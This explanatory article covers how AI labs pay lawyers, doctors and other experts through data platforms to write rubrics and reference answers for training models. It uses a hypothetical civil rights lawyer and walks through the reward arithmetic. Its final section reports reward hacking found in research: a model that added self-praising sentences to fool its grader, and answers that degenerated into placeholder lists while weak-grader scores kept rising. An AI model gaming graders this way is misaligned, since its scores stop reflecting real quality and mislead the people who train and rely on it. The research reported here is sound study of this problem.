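# Why AI labs pay lawyers, doctors and other experts up to $400 an hour to train models

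## What was reported in October 2026, and who are the parties?

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta develop large AI models, and they depend on people to show those models what good work looks like. These people now include lawyers, doctors, physicists and engineers, who write tasks like those in their own jobs, write answers to them, and grade the models' output. Most work remotely and part-time as self-employed contractors, and few deal with a lab directly. Companies called data platforms recruit and pay them to produce or grade training data, then sell that data to the labs.

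In mid-October 2026, Bloomberg reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to train AI models, the highest rate in its report. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), a summary of the Bloomberg report, other listings offered $170 an hour to experts in condensed-matter physics (the physics of solids and liquids) and up to $120 to software engineers, all to "help train next-generation AI systems".

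### What a listing proves

Taken literally, the PYMNTS headline overstates the evidence in two ways. A platform normally pays the lawyer, rather than an AI lab, and $400 an hour is the maximum rate offered. *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*, a short EconoTimes item on the same figures, cautions that the rates apply to particular openings and don't show how much specialist work there is or how regularly a contractor gets any.

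A listing shows that a recruiter advertised up to $400 an hour that month for one kind of lawyer. That is some evidence of demand, but it is probably weaker than it looks, because a high maximum rate attracts applicants and costs the recruiter nothing until somebody qualifies for it.

The terms of these listings matter more than the advertised rate. Handshake's *Radiology Professional*, a listing for radiologists with at least four years of experience, sets no minimum hours, gives 5 to 20 hours as the usual average (presumably per week), and makes placement depend on whether a project is open. A radiologist could pass every check, wait two months for a project and then get six hours of work. The advertised rate would be the same as for a colleague who worked every evening of those two months, but the effective hourly pay would be lower, because it is the money received divided by all the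 hours spent, including unpaid tests, reading and waiting.

Pay also varies widely between contractors. EconoTimes mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor, with years of experience in data work, made in a week. On AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a job board that collects listings from dozens of platforms, the median of 3,262 advertised rates in early December 2026 was $50 an hour, far below $400. Some offers are higher than $400. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises an earlier Bloomberg report, says the platform Surge AI offered as much as $1,000 an hour for the expertise of startup chief executives and venture capital partners.

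### From lab to contractor

Suppose a lab finds that its model writes poor memos on employment law. It orders a batch of legal tasks, with answers and grading instructions, from a data platform. The platform advertises for lawyers, tests them, signs them up as contractors, hands out the tasks, has other people review the results, and delivers the finished data. The lab then uses the data to train or test a model. The lab pays the platform, which pays the contractors and keeps the difference.

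The chain can be longer, and the person at the far end may see little of it. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese-language article, describes a contractor given the pseudonym Katya. She had moved from freelance journalism to content marketing, then watched AI automate much of that field. A LinkedIn post from a company called Crossing Hurdles advertised copywriting work from $45 an hour. The link led to a different company, Mercor, where an AI interviewer named Melvin questioned her about her résumé. Some weeks later she joined several hundred people who were inventing questions that users might ask a chatbot, writing ideal answers, and listing in detail what made an answer ideal. Nobody told her whose model it was, and the managers spoke only of "the client".

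Katya represents one of several types of expert contractor. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of underemployed writers, professionals coping with layoffs, people who add the work to a full-time job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find jobs. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) mentions Melania Poonacha, a practising pediatric hospitalist in San Francisco who does the work 10 hours a week for side income.

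Mercor is the platform mentioned most often in this coverage. Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha, all 19 at the time, founded it in 2023 as a recruitment platform that used AI interviews to match overseas engineers with technology companies. According to 凤凰网, AI developers then began asking whether Mercor could find professionals to produce training data, and so many asked that the company changed its business. By 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion. By its own count, about 30,000 professionals work through Mercor each week, which is consistent with Bloomberg Law's description of tens of thousands of experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

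Its competitors started in different businesses. Scale AI and Surge AI began in data labelling, and they hired many of the thousands of people who wrote sample replies for ChatGPT and graded its answers. Handshake is a careers network for students and graduates, and its AI arm now places them and working professionals on training projects. Turing, a San Francisco company, calls itself a "research accelerator for frontier AI labs" in *Medical Experts*, a listing for American doctors on AITraining.jobs. Prolific is a British company. According to Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, two Oxford doctoral students built it to find participants for research studies, and AI developers now use it as well. Prolific's customers choose what kind of people they want, how many, and how much to pay each one.

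According to Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025), several of these companies market themselves as a sort of Uber for AI-training talent. The comparison is fair for the contracts but less apt for the product, because a lab can keep reusing a lawyer's graded memo, unlike a taxi ride.

Some developers recruit experts themselves. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, runs its own platform, Xpert. According to *Xpertbench* (2026), the platform has about 3,000 experts, made up of people with master's degrees and doctorates from leading Chinese universities and people with 2 to 10 years of practice in fields such as finance, law and healthcare. Labs also use experts to measure models as well as to train them. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test of how well models do real professional tasks, drew on people with at least 4 years in their occupation and 14 on average. Each had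 to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

### Why the work moved to professionals

Building a large language model takes two broad stages, and experts matter mainly in the second. In the first, called pretraining, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next word in an enormous body of text (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). After each round of predictions, a procedure slightly changes the numbers inside the model to make the correct words more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is the next word on the page. The model picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning this way, but the task it learns is continuing text. Given a question about a landlord's duties, it might continue with a sound answer, a confident wrong one of the sort people post on forums, or more questions.

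Post-training comes next and is meant to make the model useful and reliable. The model first trains on examples of good answers written by people. Then, in reinforcement learning, it tries many answers and a procedure shifts it towards the ones that score higher. For the first chatbots, the scores came from people who ranked several answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

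Neither the ranking nor the older labelling work required professional training. Rutgers University's summary of a study of data companies by Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol gives the example of drawing boxes around motorcycles in photographs. Pay was often very low. Kenyans earned less than $2 an hour for the labelling that made ChatGPT less toxic, and OpenAI was criticised for outsourcing the work to them (Fortune, 2024). *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026) introduces a book in which Posada, a Yale scholar, describes how Venezuelans became some of the industry's most important data workers during their country's economic collapse and the pandemic, on platforms that paid by the task.

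Ranking by laypeople is limited because the model learns to please the people who rank. A reader without medical training can see that an answer is clear and courteous but will often miss a wrong dose. 凤凰网 reports that around 2025 the industry increasingly feared a plateau because chatbots trained on such rankings were very good at sounding clever but still too unreliable for much real work.

Software was the exception because a computer can check code without human judgment. It compiles and runs the program, then compares the output with what the task required, such as printing "HELLO WORLD". A model can therefore make thousands of attempts, get a dependable score for each, and improve by trial and error. Mathematics problems with a definite answer can be checked in much the same way.

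A program alone can't reliably grade a legal memo. A memo on whether a dismissed employee can sue for discrimination might read well, name the correct statute and cite real cases, but fail to mention that the employee has only a limited number of days to file a charge with the responsible federal agency. A civil rights attorney would fail that memo at once. A program can confirm that the cases exist, but it can't identify the omission as fatal until someone who practises in the field has said so. Medicine falls in between, because a biopsy may later settle which disease the patient had, but whether to order the biopsy, and how urgently, remains a matter of judgement.

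So the labs began making tests where none existed. 凤凰网 reports that they have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write strict and thorough standards for good work in their fields. These standards usually take the form of a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually with points, for scoring an answer to a task. A lab pays a civil rights attorney in particular mainly to get the attorney's view of what counts as a good answer, in a form it can apply to many attempts by the model.

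The October listings also include software engineers, at up to $120 an hour. A likely reason is that code can pass every test and still be insecure, hard to maintain, or not what the customer wanted.

The change also took longer than recent headlines suggest. As early as August 2024, Fortune reported that hiring doctors, lawyers and scientists to label data was pushing up costs. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, dates the wider spread of white-collar gigs to 2026. Rutgers describes the era of simple annotation by low-paid workers as largely over at the leading labs, but Yang (2026), in *An AI job boom*, finds an expanding global workforce still categorising, labelling and moderating text, images, audio and video. Both accounts can be true if the leading labs have moved away from simple annotation and the rest of the industry has not. The October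 coverage includes both kinds of work, with EconoTimes listing assignments that range from tagging objects in images to assessing answers in law and medicine. The form of employment seems to have carried over from the old work to the new. Posada argues, in Hendrix's summary, that gig-style terms are now reaching doctors and lawyers.

### Two signs of growth

PYMNTS repeats two figures that suggest a boom. One is that data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States. The ranking is real, but it covers an earlier period and a broader group of workers than an article about lawyers earning $400 an hour implies. Becker's Hospital Review's *25 fastest-growing jobs in the US* explains that LinkedIn calculated a growth rate for each job title from millions of jobs its members started between January 2023 and July 2025, excluding internships and volunteer,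 interim and student roles. That period ended more than a year before the October report. LinkedIn's description of the job, which Cheapism reproduces, covers people who label and review data, including those who draw boxes around motorcycles in images. A lawyer who grades memos two evenings a week, however, may never list that work as a job on their profile.

The World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026) gives the one absolute number in circulation, 1.3 million new roles worldwide, but that figure combines annotators with AI engineers and the engineers who fit AI systems to a customer's needs. The LinkedIn list is decent evidence that data work in general grew quickly up to mid-2025, but it provides very little evidence about experts.

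The other figure is that experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific. On its customer page, *The right expertise, when your project needs it*, the company doesn't give this percentage but claims more than 200,000 participants, including over 20,000 verified healthcare professionals in 42 countries. An undated Prolific page, *Train your models with verified domain expert participants, on demand*, gives a count of more than 54,000 experts. That would be 27% of 200,000, so 30% is plausible, though the two counts may come from different years. Prolific sells access to these experts and also decides who counts as one. Its specialist categories include language experts and trained AI evaluators as well as doctors. The percentage is based on who has signed up, so a physician who has never received a study counts the same as one who works every week.

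## What does an expert do, from application to finished task?

A lawyer who has signed up with a data platform still has several steps to complete before getting paid work. Helen, a hypothetical lawyer, has spent eight years at a legal-aid office bringing cases against landlords and police departments. She applies to Mercor, whose help pages and research papers describe the whole process in some detail. The specifics vary by platform.

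### From listing to contract

The listing Helen answers may be for a pool of candidates rather than a specific job. The page for Mercor's closed listing *Public Interest Law (Civil Law / Environmental Law)* directs lawyers to such a pool, which stays open whether or not any project needs them. Mercor doesn't accept or reject anyone for the pool. It invites members to particular projects when their field comes up, which can take a week or several months. Paralegals and compliance specialists can join too, but individual projects tend to have stricter requirements. Mercor required a law degree, active bar admission and at least three years of full-time public-interest work for one project aimed at civil rights attorneys, and wanted five years at an employer such as the ACLU or a state attorney general's office for another.

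According to Mercor, Helen applies by uploading a résumé, filling in any forms the project needs, confirming that she can legally work from where she lives, and taking an interview of about 20 minutes with an AI system. The system asks her questions about her field over webcam, transcribes her answers and evaluates them. She can retake the interview up to three times, though hiring managers see how often she did. Mercor calls the interview its "standard and only method for screening candidates", but some projects follow it with a longer test.

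*The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Mercor, describes how they vetted experts for one project. They needed professionals in law, medicine, consulting and investment banking to write a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks for comparing models. Each expert first had an interview of 30 to 45 minutes. Those who showed excellent knowledge of their field, and who reasoned and communicated well, went on to a paid assessment of one to two hours, in which they had to write prompts and rubrics. Those who passed received a contract. The project had 137 experts, with more than seven years of experience on average, and the team gave priority to people who had labelled data before. An excellent litigator could fail the assessment, because litigation doesn't require the skill of writing criteria that a stranger can apply.

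Mercor now describes a longer test to applicants, the work trial, which it says takes four to six hours. Helen may take only one paid trial, however many offers she gets. She is paid whether or not she gets onto the project, provided she made a complete attempt in good faith, but she gets no individual feedback. Mercor pays people to take its training course, Rubric Academy, only when the course is part of a trial or a live contract, so a lawyer who takes it while still applying is not paid.

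Helen signs a confidentiality agreement before the trial begins, and probably another for the project itself. Mercor says the agreement, called the Confidential Information and Inventions Assignment Agreement, is meant to protect the client's data and intellectual property. If Helen is offered a project, she also gets an offer letter, a worker agreement, a tax form and an identity check, for which Mercor requires a government-issued document and a short selfie video.

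An outside screening company then runs a background check, which usually takes five to seven business days and requires seven years of Helen's addresses. For legal roles, Mercor says the check may extend beyond criminal records to sanctions lists, professional disciplinary databases and lawsuits over fraud or malpractice. It would probably reveal a suspended licence, but it doesn't test Helen's skill at civil rights law. The only evidence of that is her résumé, a 20-minute interview with an AI and, on some projects, the trial.

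Finally, she gets accounts for the project's software and installs a time tracker. She may still have no tasks to do. Mercor's *RL Studio (RLS)*, a guide to the program in which contractors write and review tasks, explains an error message that appears when an account works but nobody has assigned it any.

### The kinds of task

Suppose a man asks whether he can sue a city and one of its police officers. The officer detained him outside a shop for four hours, with no apparent grounds, and let him go without charge. The client, like Helen, is invented. A lab could order several quite different products from her based on this one question.

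The quickest task is a comparison. Helen reads two answers from the model and picks the better one, and the lab gets a record of her choice. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, defended this older method in *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler recorded in October 2025. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, brought up Kant's view that no rubric can capture taste. Foody answered that people with taste can instead compare pairs of responses many times, until the model learns their preferences. But a choice alone doesn't record what was wrong with the rejected answer.

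Helen can also write the reference answer, a reply she would be happy to send to the client herself. The lab uses it as an example for the model to imitate and a standard for judging other answers. Some projects also ask for her reasoning steps: which claim she considered first, why she set another aside, where she looked up the deadline. Contractors write these steps in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, according to *你可能會是下個目標* ("You could be the next target"), a repost of the March 2026 investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine. The industry calls the result a "reasoning trace", and the model is meant to follow it on similar tasks.

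A rubric takes more thought, because the lab can apply it to thousands of answers that Helen will never read. Bencheck and colleagues wanted each criterion to be an objective, specific and self-contained statement about the answer that a person or a grader model (an AI model that applies the rubric) could mark as pass or fail. They compared criteria to unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of code. Their law tasks averaged 14 criteria each.

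The criteria in a rubric vary by project. micro1, another data platform, has told tax experts to score only what the final answer states, such as the choice of tax credit, the dollar amounts and the forms to file, and not the reasoning. A model that reached the right figure for a bad reason would get full marks on that rubric, and catching the problem would require a separate check of its reasoning.

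When grading, Helen applies a rubric, written by her or a colleague, to the model's answers, and the lab receives the scores, often with written comments. Judging by Mercor's standing listing for lawyers, graders check whether a contract clause does what the model claims and whether a citation supports the point. They also flag answers that state the law correctly but "would still lose", given the court or the facts. For some openings, such as Mercor's *Public Interest Attorney (Civil Justice Expert)*, this kind of review is the main job, across matters from housing to debt collection.

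Labs sometimes want rubrics only for prompts their model can't yet handle, which contractors call "stumpers". Helen might ask the model the detention question, get a decent answer, and then make the facts harder. She could have the client wait 23 months before asking, or have the officer working for a federal task force that day, which may put him outside the usual statute. The lab receives the prompt the model failed on, normally with a rubric and a reference answer. For *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a later Mercor benchmark, experts tried their drafts on leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and used the failures to revise them. This work gets harder as models improve, and they have improved fast. The top score for APEX-Agents was 24% in January 2026 and is now 82.4% on Mercor's leaderboard, though Mercor revised the benchmark in between.

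Foody divides all of this into two kinds of data: examples for a model to learn from and ways to measure whether it has succeeded. He considers the measures more valuable because a model can practise against them. By that reckoning, Helen's rubric is worth more to a lab than her finished memo, though a client would value the memo more.

### Building a simulated workplace

The biggest assignments need a team of experts to build a simulated workplace for the lab. AI agents, which are models that carry out work in many steps using ordinary software, need such a place to practise because a law firm, for example, can't readily share its clients' files. The experts invent an office and the work to be done in it.

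Vidgen and colleagues had experts write a scenario based on projects from their own careers, for instance consultants advising a wellness company on a five-year expansion. The experts then took roles such as partner or associate, with one of them playing the customer, and ran the project for 5 to 10 days. They sent emails, did research, argued over scope and produced the spreadsheets, reports and slides that a real customer would have received. According to Mercor (2026), Box, a file-storage company, helped define what a realistic file system looks like, and Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, commented on the legal scenarios.

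The team finished 33 workplaces, 12 of them in law. Each workplace has at least nine applications, including mail, chat and a calendar, and the average across all 33 is 166 files. In 22 of the workplaces, every company is fictional. Agents have no web search, so that each run starts from the same information.

Experts wrote the tasks only after that, between 8 and 20 for each workplace. One task is to calculate the ratio of a company's share price to its earnings per share, taking the price from a valuation model in one file and the earnings from the annual accounts in another. The answer is a single number, but an agent that opens an outdated file will get it wrong. The experts also had a survey to guide them. The 92 lawyers surveyed said they spent about a quarter of their core work time on legal research, more than on any other part. Research is also the largest category of law tasks in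 the benchmark, with 47 of 160.

Commercial projects follow the same pattern, apparently on tighter schedules. One worker in *你可能會是下個目標* recalled spending several 16-hour days producing documents, which another team then used as raw material for stumpers. Mercor's training materials specified a hundred or more documents per scenario. Workers didn't know how many such teams existed, but a reference to "Management Consulting World No. 133" suggests there were many.

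Helen's version would look like her own shared drive. In the listing that required bar admission, Mercor asked attorneys to create intake notes, case-summary memos, pleadings, advocacy letters and email threads, along with stand-ins for research services such as Westlaw. She knows which papers such a file would contain and what errors they tend to have. She might put one detention date in the intake note and another in the police report, and leave the agent to notice that the filing deadline depends on which is right.

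Builders may use models to help write the documents in a simulated workplace. The speaker in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* describes using models heavily for this, then loading the files into clones of Google's office programs. The speaker's example is a legal task, comparing two companies' maximum liability under an oil and petroleum statute.

### One rubric, line by line

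Here is a rubric Helen might write for the man whom the officer detained. The rubric, the answer and its score are all invented.

| Criterion | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that the officer will probably claim qualified immunity, and what the client must show to defeat it | 5 | 5 |
| Gives the right limitation period and the date from which it runs | 4 | 4 |
| States that the city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the detention | 4 | 0 |
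| Sets out clear next steps | 2 | 2 |
| Cites a case that does not exist | −6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **15 at most** | **11** |

The client would normally sue under Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights. Qualified immunity protects an officer from paying damages unless the right was clearly established at the time, and courts usually look for an earlier decision on closely similar facts. A layperson can check whether an answer mentions qualified immunity, but it takes a lawyer to notice that the answer wrongly applies the defence to the city, which cannot use it, or relies on a precedent involving an armed suspect. Helen gives this line the most points because the defence can end the claim against the officer before trial.

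The limitation period is easy to get wrong because Section 1983 doesn't set one. Courts borrow the state's period for personal injury claims, which is two years in California and three in New York. If the police released a man without charge, the period starts when he is released. If he also wants to bring claims under state law, he may have to notify the city much sooner, within six months in California and 90 days in New York. An answer could give the correct deadline for the wrong claim, and only someone who files these cases is likely to notice.

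The requirement of a policy or custom comes from *Monell v. Department of Social Services*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision. In most injury cases an employer is liable for what its employees do on the job, but under Section 1983 the client has to show that the city itself was at fault, such as through an official policy, a widespread practice or a serious failure to train its officers. In the invented answer, the city is responsible because the officer was on duty. That reasoning is sensible and clearly put, but it is legally wrong, so the answer loses all 4 points.

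It takes an expert like Helen to judge whether an answer gives the right next steps, such as asking for the body-camera footage before the department deletes it, rather than just whether it gives any. She gives the line only 2 points because good next steps are of little use if the legal analysis is wrong.

The penalty covers a mistake that real lawyers have made. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Helen's expertise is needed least for this line, since a program can check whether a cited case exists. But citing a real case for something it never decided does almost as much damage, and she may well want to add a criterion for that.

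So the answer earns 5, 4 and 2 points, or 11 of 15. Setting the weights also takes a good deal of legal judgement. An answer that met every other criterion but included one invented case would score 9, less than the honest but incomplete answer. Because the penalty is larger than any single reward, a model could never gain points by inventing a case to satisfy one criterion.

The weights are open to argument in other respects. An answer that explained the *Monell* rule but left out the deadline would also score 11. Yet missing the deadline can lose a client the whole case, while someone who misunderstands the city's liability may still have a claim against the officer. Helen might therefore raise the rubric line for the deadline to 6 points, though another civil rights lawyer might disagree.

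The score also depends on the scoring method. Bencheck and colleagues report the unweighted percentage of criteria met. If the last line became "every cited case exists", the same answer would meet four of five criteria and score 80% by their method, rather than 73%. Vidgen and colleagues keep only criteria they regard as essential and count a task as done only when the agent meets all of them, so the answer would fail under their method.

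### Checking the work

Helen writes all of this in stages. On the project that Bencheck and colleagues describe, an expert first submitted the prompt alone, and a reviewer approved it, asked for changes or rejected it. The expert wrote the rubric only after the prompt was approved, and a reviewer checked the rubric too. The legal sources had to be free to use, so an expert who needed a paywalled source had to find a substitute or write one. In Mercor's task software, new contractors normally work on one task at a time until a reviewer has approved their first.

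The reviewer may be a peer. The 256 experts behind APEX-Agents, for example, worked as both contributors and reviewers. Mercor advises project designers to give reviewers a rubric for scoring contractors' submissions, and to illustrate the instructions with good examples in green and bad ones in red.

Software also helps check the work. Bencheck and colleagues gave experts in-house tools, built on language models, that immediately commented on their drafts, though the experts remained responsible for the result. Foody says models also help Mercor spot graders who are tired or not trying very hard.

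The usual check on grading work is whether graders agree with each other. Mercor recommends starting graders on tasks whose correct scores are already known, closely reviewing the first few they complete, and having several people rate the same answer. If their scores differ, the rubric or the instructions may be ambiguous. Foody doesn't want perfect agreement, at least from the poets Mercor hires, because too much consensus would lose the unusual cases.

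In the slowest and most demanding check on record, Vidgen and colleagues took 96 of their 480 tasks and had experts who had neither written nor reviewed them do the work from scratch. About one task in ten had a minor fault in the prompt, the rubric or the accompanying data, even after several rounds of review. The team then applied the corrections to the remaining tasks. Mercor was about to publish this benchmark under its own name, and a private batch with a deadline probably gets less care. The exercise also showed that experts overestimate how long their tasks take. They had guessed an average of 1.70 hours for this sample, and the actual average was 1.37.

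All these checks depend on a human having done the work, so platforms forbid contractors from handing it to a chatbot. Mercor lets them use AI to correct grammar and lightly polish phrasing, but not to grade a model's response or write the justification for a grade. Under Handshake's *Original Work and Prohibition on Usage of LLMs Policy*, contractors must keep their notes and drafts for at least 90 days after delivery. Handshake suspends payment if it suspects AI use. If it concludes that the contractor did use AI, it pays nothing for the work or the time spent on it and may end the contract. iMerit, another data company, removes people from projects for the same offence but allows an appeal, according to its *AI Training & Integrity*.

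The ban makes commercial sense because a lab that wanted a chatbot's opinion could get one without paying a lawyer. Another reason is the risk of what researchers call model collapse, in which models that train on other models' output gradually get worse. Oddly, the platform may still use models to comment on Helen's rubric or fill a simulated workplace, while she may not use one to draft a criterion.

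The rule against AI-written work is hard to enforce. Mercor tells contractors that the difference between human and AI writing is generally apparent, but a retail expert in *你可能會是下個目標* easily got round the rule. After managers cut her target time per task from eight hours to three and a half, she asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to word a prompt they couldn't answer, then had a different chatbot make the result sound more human. One case can't show how common this is, but employees of data companies describe keeping AI-written work out as a constant battle.

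The platform delivers a finished task as a package. In Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*, a September 2026 revision of the benchmark, each package contains the instruction to the agent, the rubric, an expert's reference answer, descriptive data, and the files of the workplace where the task is set. Mercor prohibits training on this public set, but the packages that labs buy for training are presumably similar.

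Helen may never learn who bought her work. In its standing listing, Mercor promises to name the client when it invites someone to a project. According to the investigation, however, platforms usually give projects codenames and, as Katya's managers did, refer only to "the client". Contracts forbid workers who discover the client's name from telling anyone, even colleagues.

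## How does an expert's rubric change a model?

A finished package like Helen's changes a model only when the lab trains on it, which the lab can do in three ways. The model can imitate her reference answer, a second model can learn her preferences from pairs of answers, or a grader model can apply her rubric to the model's own attempts.

### Imitating the reference answer

Imitation uses the same word-by-word prediction as pretraining, but the text is Helen's answer to the client's question. Suppose she wrote that a client in California has two years from his release to sue. If the model gave "two" a probability of 20% and "three" 50%, the update moves some probability from "three" to "two".

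Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained the mathematics model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) this way first, then with reinforcement learning.

In an hour, Helen can write at best one good answer to one question. The training update gives all her words equal weight, so the deadline matters no more than a polite phrase in the opening sentence. Training also uses only her text, so it doesn't correct mistakes that the model would make but she never would.

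*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training a small model. After imitating expert answers, the model scored 20.4% on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. After reinforcement learning on human-written rubrics, it scored 34.8%. The comparison somewhat favours rubric training because HealthBench also scores answers by rubric.

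### Learning a reward from comparisons

*AdvancedIF*, a paper from Meta (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), describes the usual way to use choices between pairs of answers, like Helen's. The lab collects many preferences, trains a second model to predict them, and uses that model's predictions as the score in reinforcement learning.

The second model is called a reward model, and it gives any answer a single number. In the standard version, if answer A gets the number a and answer B gets b, the predicted chance that Helen prefers A is:

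chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

With a = 2 and b = 1, the predicted chance that Helen chooses A is 73%. If she chose B, the update lowers A's number and raises B's. The reward model is useful because, after enough comparisons, it can score answers to questions no lawyer has seen.

But each choice carries very little information. Helen might compare a dozen pairs of long legal answers in an hour, which would give the lab only twelve choices. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features such as length, formatting and the habits of the people who compared. If Helen preferred longer answers because they more often mentioned the deadline, the reward model might learn to favour length, and it would have no written criterion about deadlines for her to correct.

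Reward models also go out of date. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model may no longer be good enough as the main model changes, and its team kept retraining theirs on new answers. Past a certain point, training harder against a reward model makes answers worse by a more reliable standard, according to an earlier finding cited in *RubricArmor* (2026), and rubrics have the same problem.

### Scoring the model's own attempts

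With a rubric, the model first writes a group of answers to the same question. Gunjal and colleagues used 16 per question, and DeepSeek used 64. A grader model then receives each answer together with Helen's rubric and marks every criterion as met or not met. A short program adds up the points and works out the score:

score = points earned ÷ maximum positive points

The penalty for an invented case lowers the points earned but doesn't count towards the maximum, so the maximum on Helen's rubric is 15. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on medical rubrics, gives this as the standard formula and raises any negative result to zero. An answer that met none of the criteria and invented a case would score 0, the same as a blank answer.

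The score alone doesn't tell the program whether to encourage an answer. In the method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, called group relative policy optimization, the program compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. Suppose the model writes four answers about the man whom the officer detained.

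| Answer | Points | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong about when the city is liable, otherwise good | 11 | 0.73 | +0.28 |
| Meets every positive criterion but cites an invented case | 9 | 0.60 | −0.28 |
| Explains qualified immunity and nothing else | 5 | 0.33 | −1.39 |
| Meets every criterion and invents nothing | 15 | 1.00 | +1.39 |

The mean score is 0.67 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The update makes an answer's words more probable on similar questions if its advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. The flawless answer gets a push five times as strong as the one that is wrong about the city.

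The answer with the invented case met every positive criterion. Without Helen's one negative criterion, it would have tied for first place with an advantage of about +0.86, and the honest answer with the error about the city would have dropped to about −0.12. With the penalty, training instead makes the model less likely to give the answer with the invented case and more likely to give the honest one.

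Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rubric Dropout* that dividing by the maximum doesn't change the advantage, because it scales every score in the group equally. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the update step, points out that the advantage does depend on how the program computes the standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four in that calculation, as statisticians often do for small samples, would give advantages of ±0.24 and ±1.20 here.

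A more important limitation is that every word of an answer gets the same advantage. The answer that scored 11 contains a false statement about the city's liability, and the update makes that statement slightly more probable along with the rest of the answer. Training relies on repetition to correct this. Over many groups, answers with the false statement should score lower on average than answers without it.

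An answer's advantage also depends on how the other answers score. If the other three had all scored 15, the answer with 11 would have had an advantage of −1.73 instead of +0.28. Training can therefore reinforce a memo early on and discourage the same memo later, when the model usually does better. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

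That helps explain the demand for "stumpers", questions a model can't yet handle, because a question it always answers perfectly has no more training value. It also explains why labs want many criteria in a rubric. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a paper on expert rubrics, argues that many criteria give a richer signal than pass or fail because they distinguish between partly correct answers. Even if no attempt at a hard question is perfect, the model can still learn that an answer scoring 11 points is better than one scoring 5.

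### Why one rubric can be worth hundreds of dollars

Gunjal and colleagues describe rubrics as reusable reward functions, and whether a rubric is worth its price depends on that reuse. Suppose Helen spends two hours writing one at $400 an hour, which costs $800 before the platform's margin. If the lab goes through its questions five times and has the model write 16 answers to each question every time, it applies her rubric to 80 answers, so her pay comes to $10 per answer. Grading all 80 herself at 15 minutes each would take her 20 hours and cost $8,000, and the training run would have to wait for her. The lab can also use the same rubric on its next model, or keep it as a test.

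The grading itself costs very little. Yang and colleagues list the price of their cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, as $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written. If each grading reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500, a million gradings would cost about $750. The same work would cost about $16,500 with the stronger model they used as a check. That difference is one reason researchers often train with a weaker grader than they would like, although a leading lab could presumably afford the better one.

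### How models game rubrics

Training pushes a model towards whatever raises its score, which can include tricks that don't improve its work. Researchers call this reward hacking. Early in their experiments at Meta, He and colleagues saw a crude form of it when the model began to add sentences like "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" to its answers. These sentences led the grader model to give higher marks than the answers deserved.

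Most gaming is subtler and starts with ordinary grader errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) checked several grader models against a panel of three stronger ones. Before training, one of the graders, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly passed about 10% of medical criteria and wrongly failed about 7%. Random errors would only add noise, but if the grader reliably passes a certain kind of answer by mistake, training favours that kind of answer.

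The team at Scale AI therefore measured how many of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met during training were rejected by the whole panel. The share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end, most of the model's apparent new gains were not real in the panel's view. Larger versions of the model, up to 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine.

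The grader's errors fell into three groups of similar size. It passed a criterion when the answer met only part of it, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. The most common single error, at 33% of cases, was to pass a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. The grader did this even though its instructions were to fail a criterion if any part was missing.

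Helen's first line has this weakness. It gives 5 points to an answer that explains qualified immunity *and* what the client must show to defeat it. A careless grader would give all 5 for the first half, and training would then do little to teach the model the second, which is the part the client needs. She would do better to split the line in two. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a collection of legal and financial tasks with expert rubrics, requires each criterion to test only one requirement.

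Yang and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics with a weak grader. Every 20 steps, they tested it on separate questions and scored its answers with both that grader and a stronger one. Both scores rose at first. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the weak grader's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger grader's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the model's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

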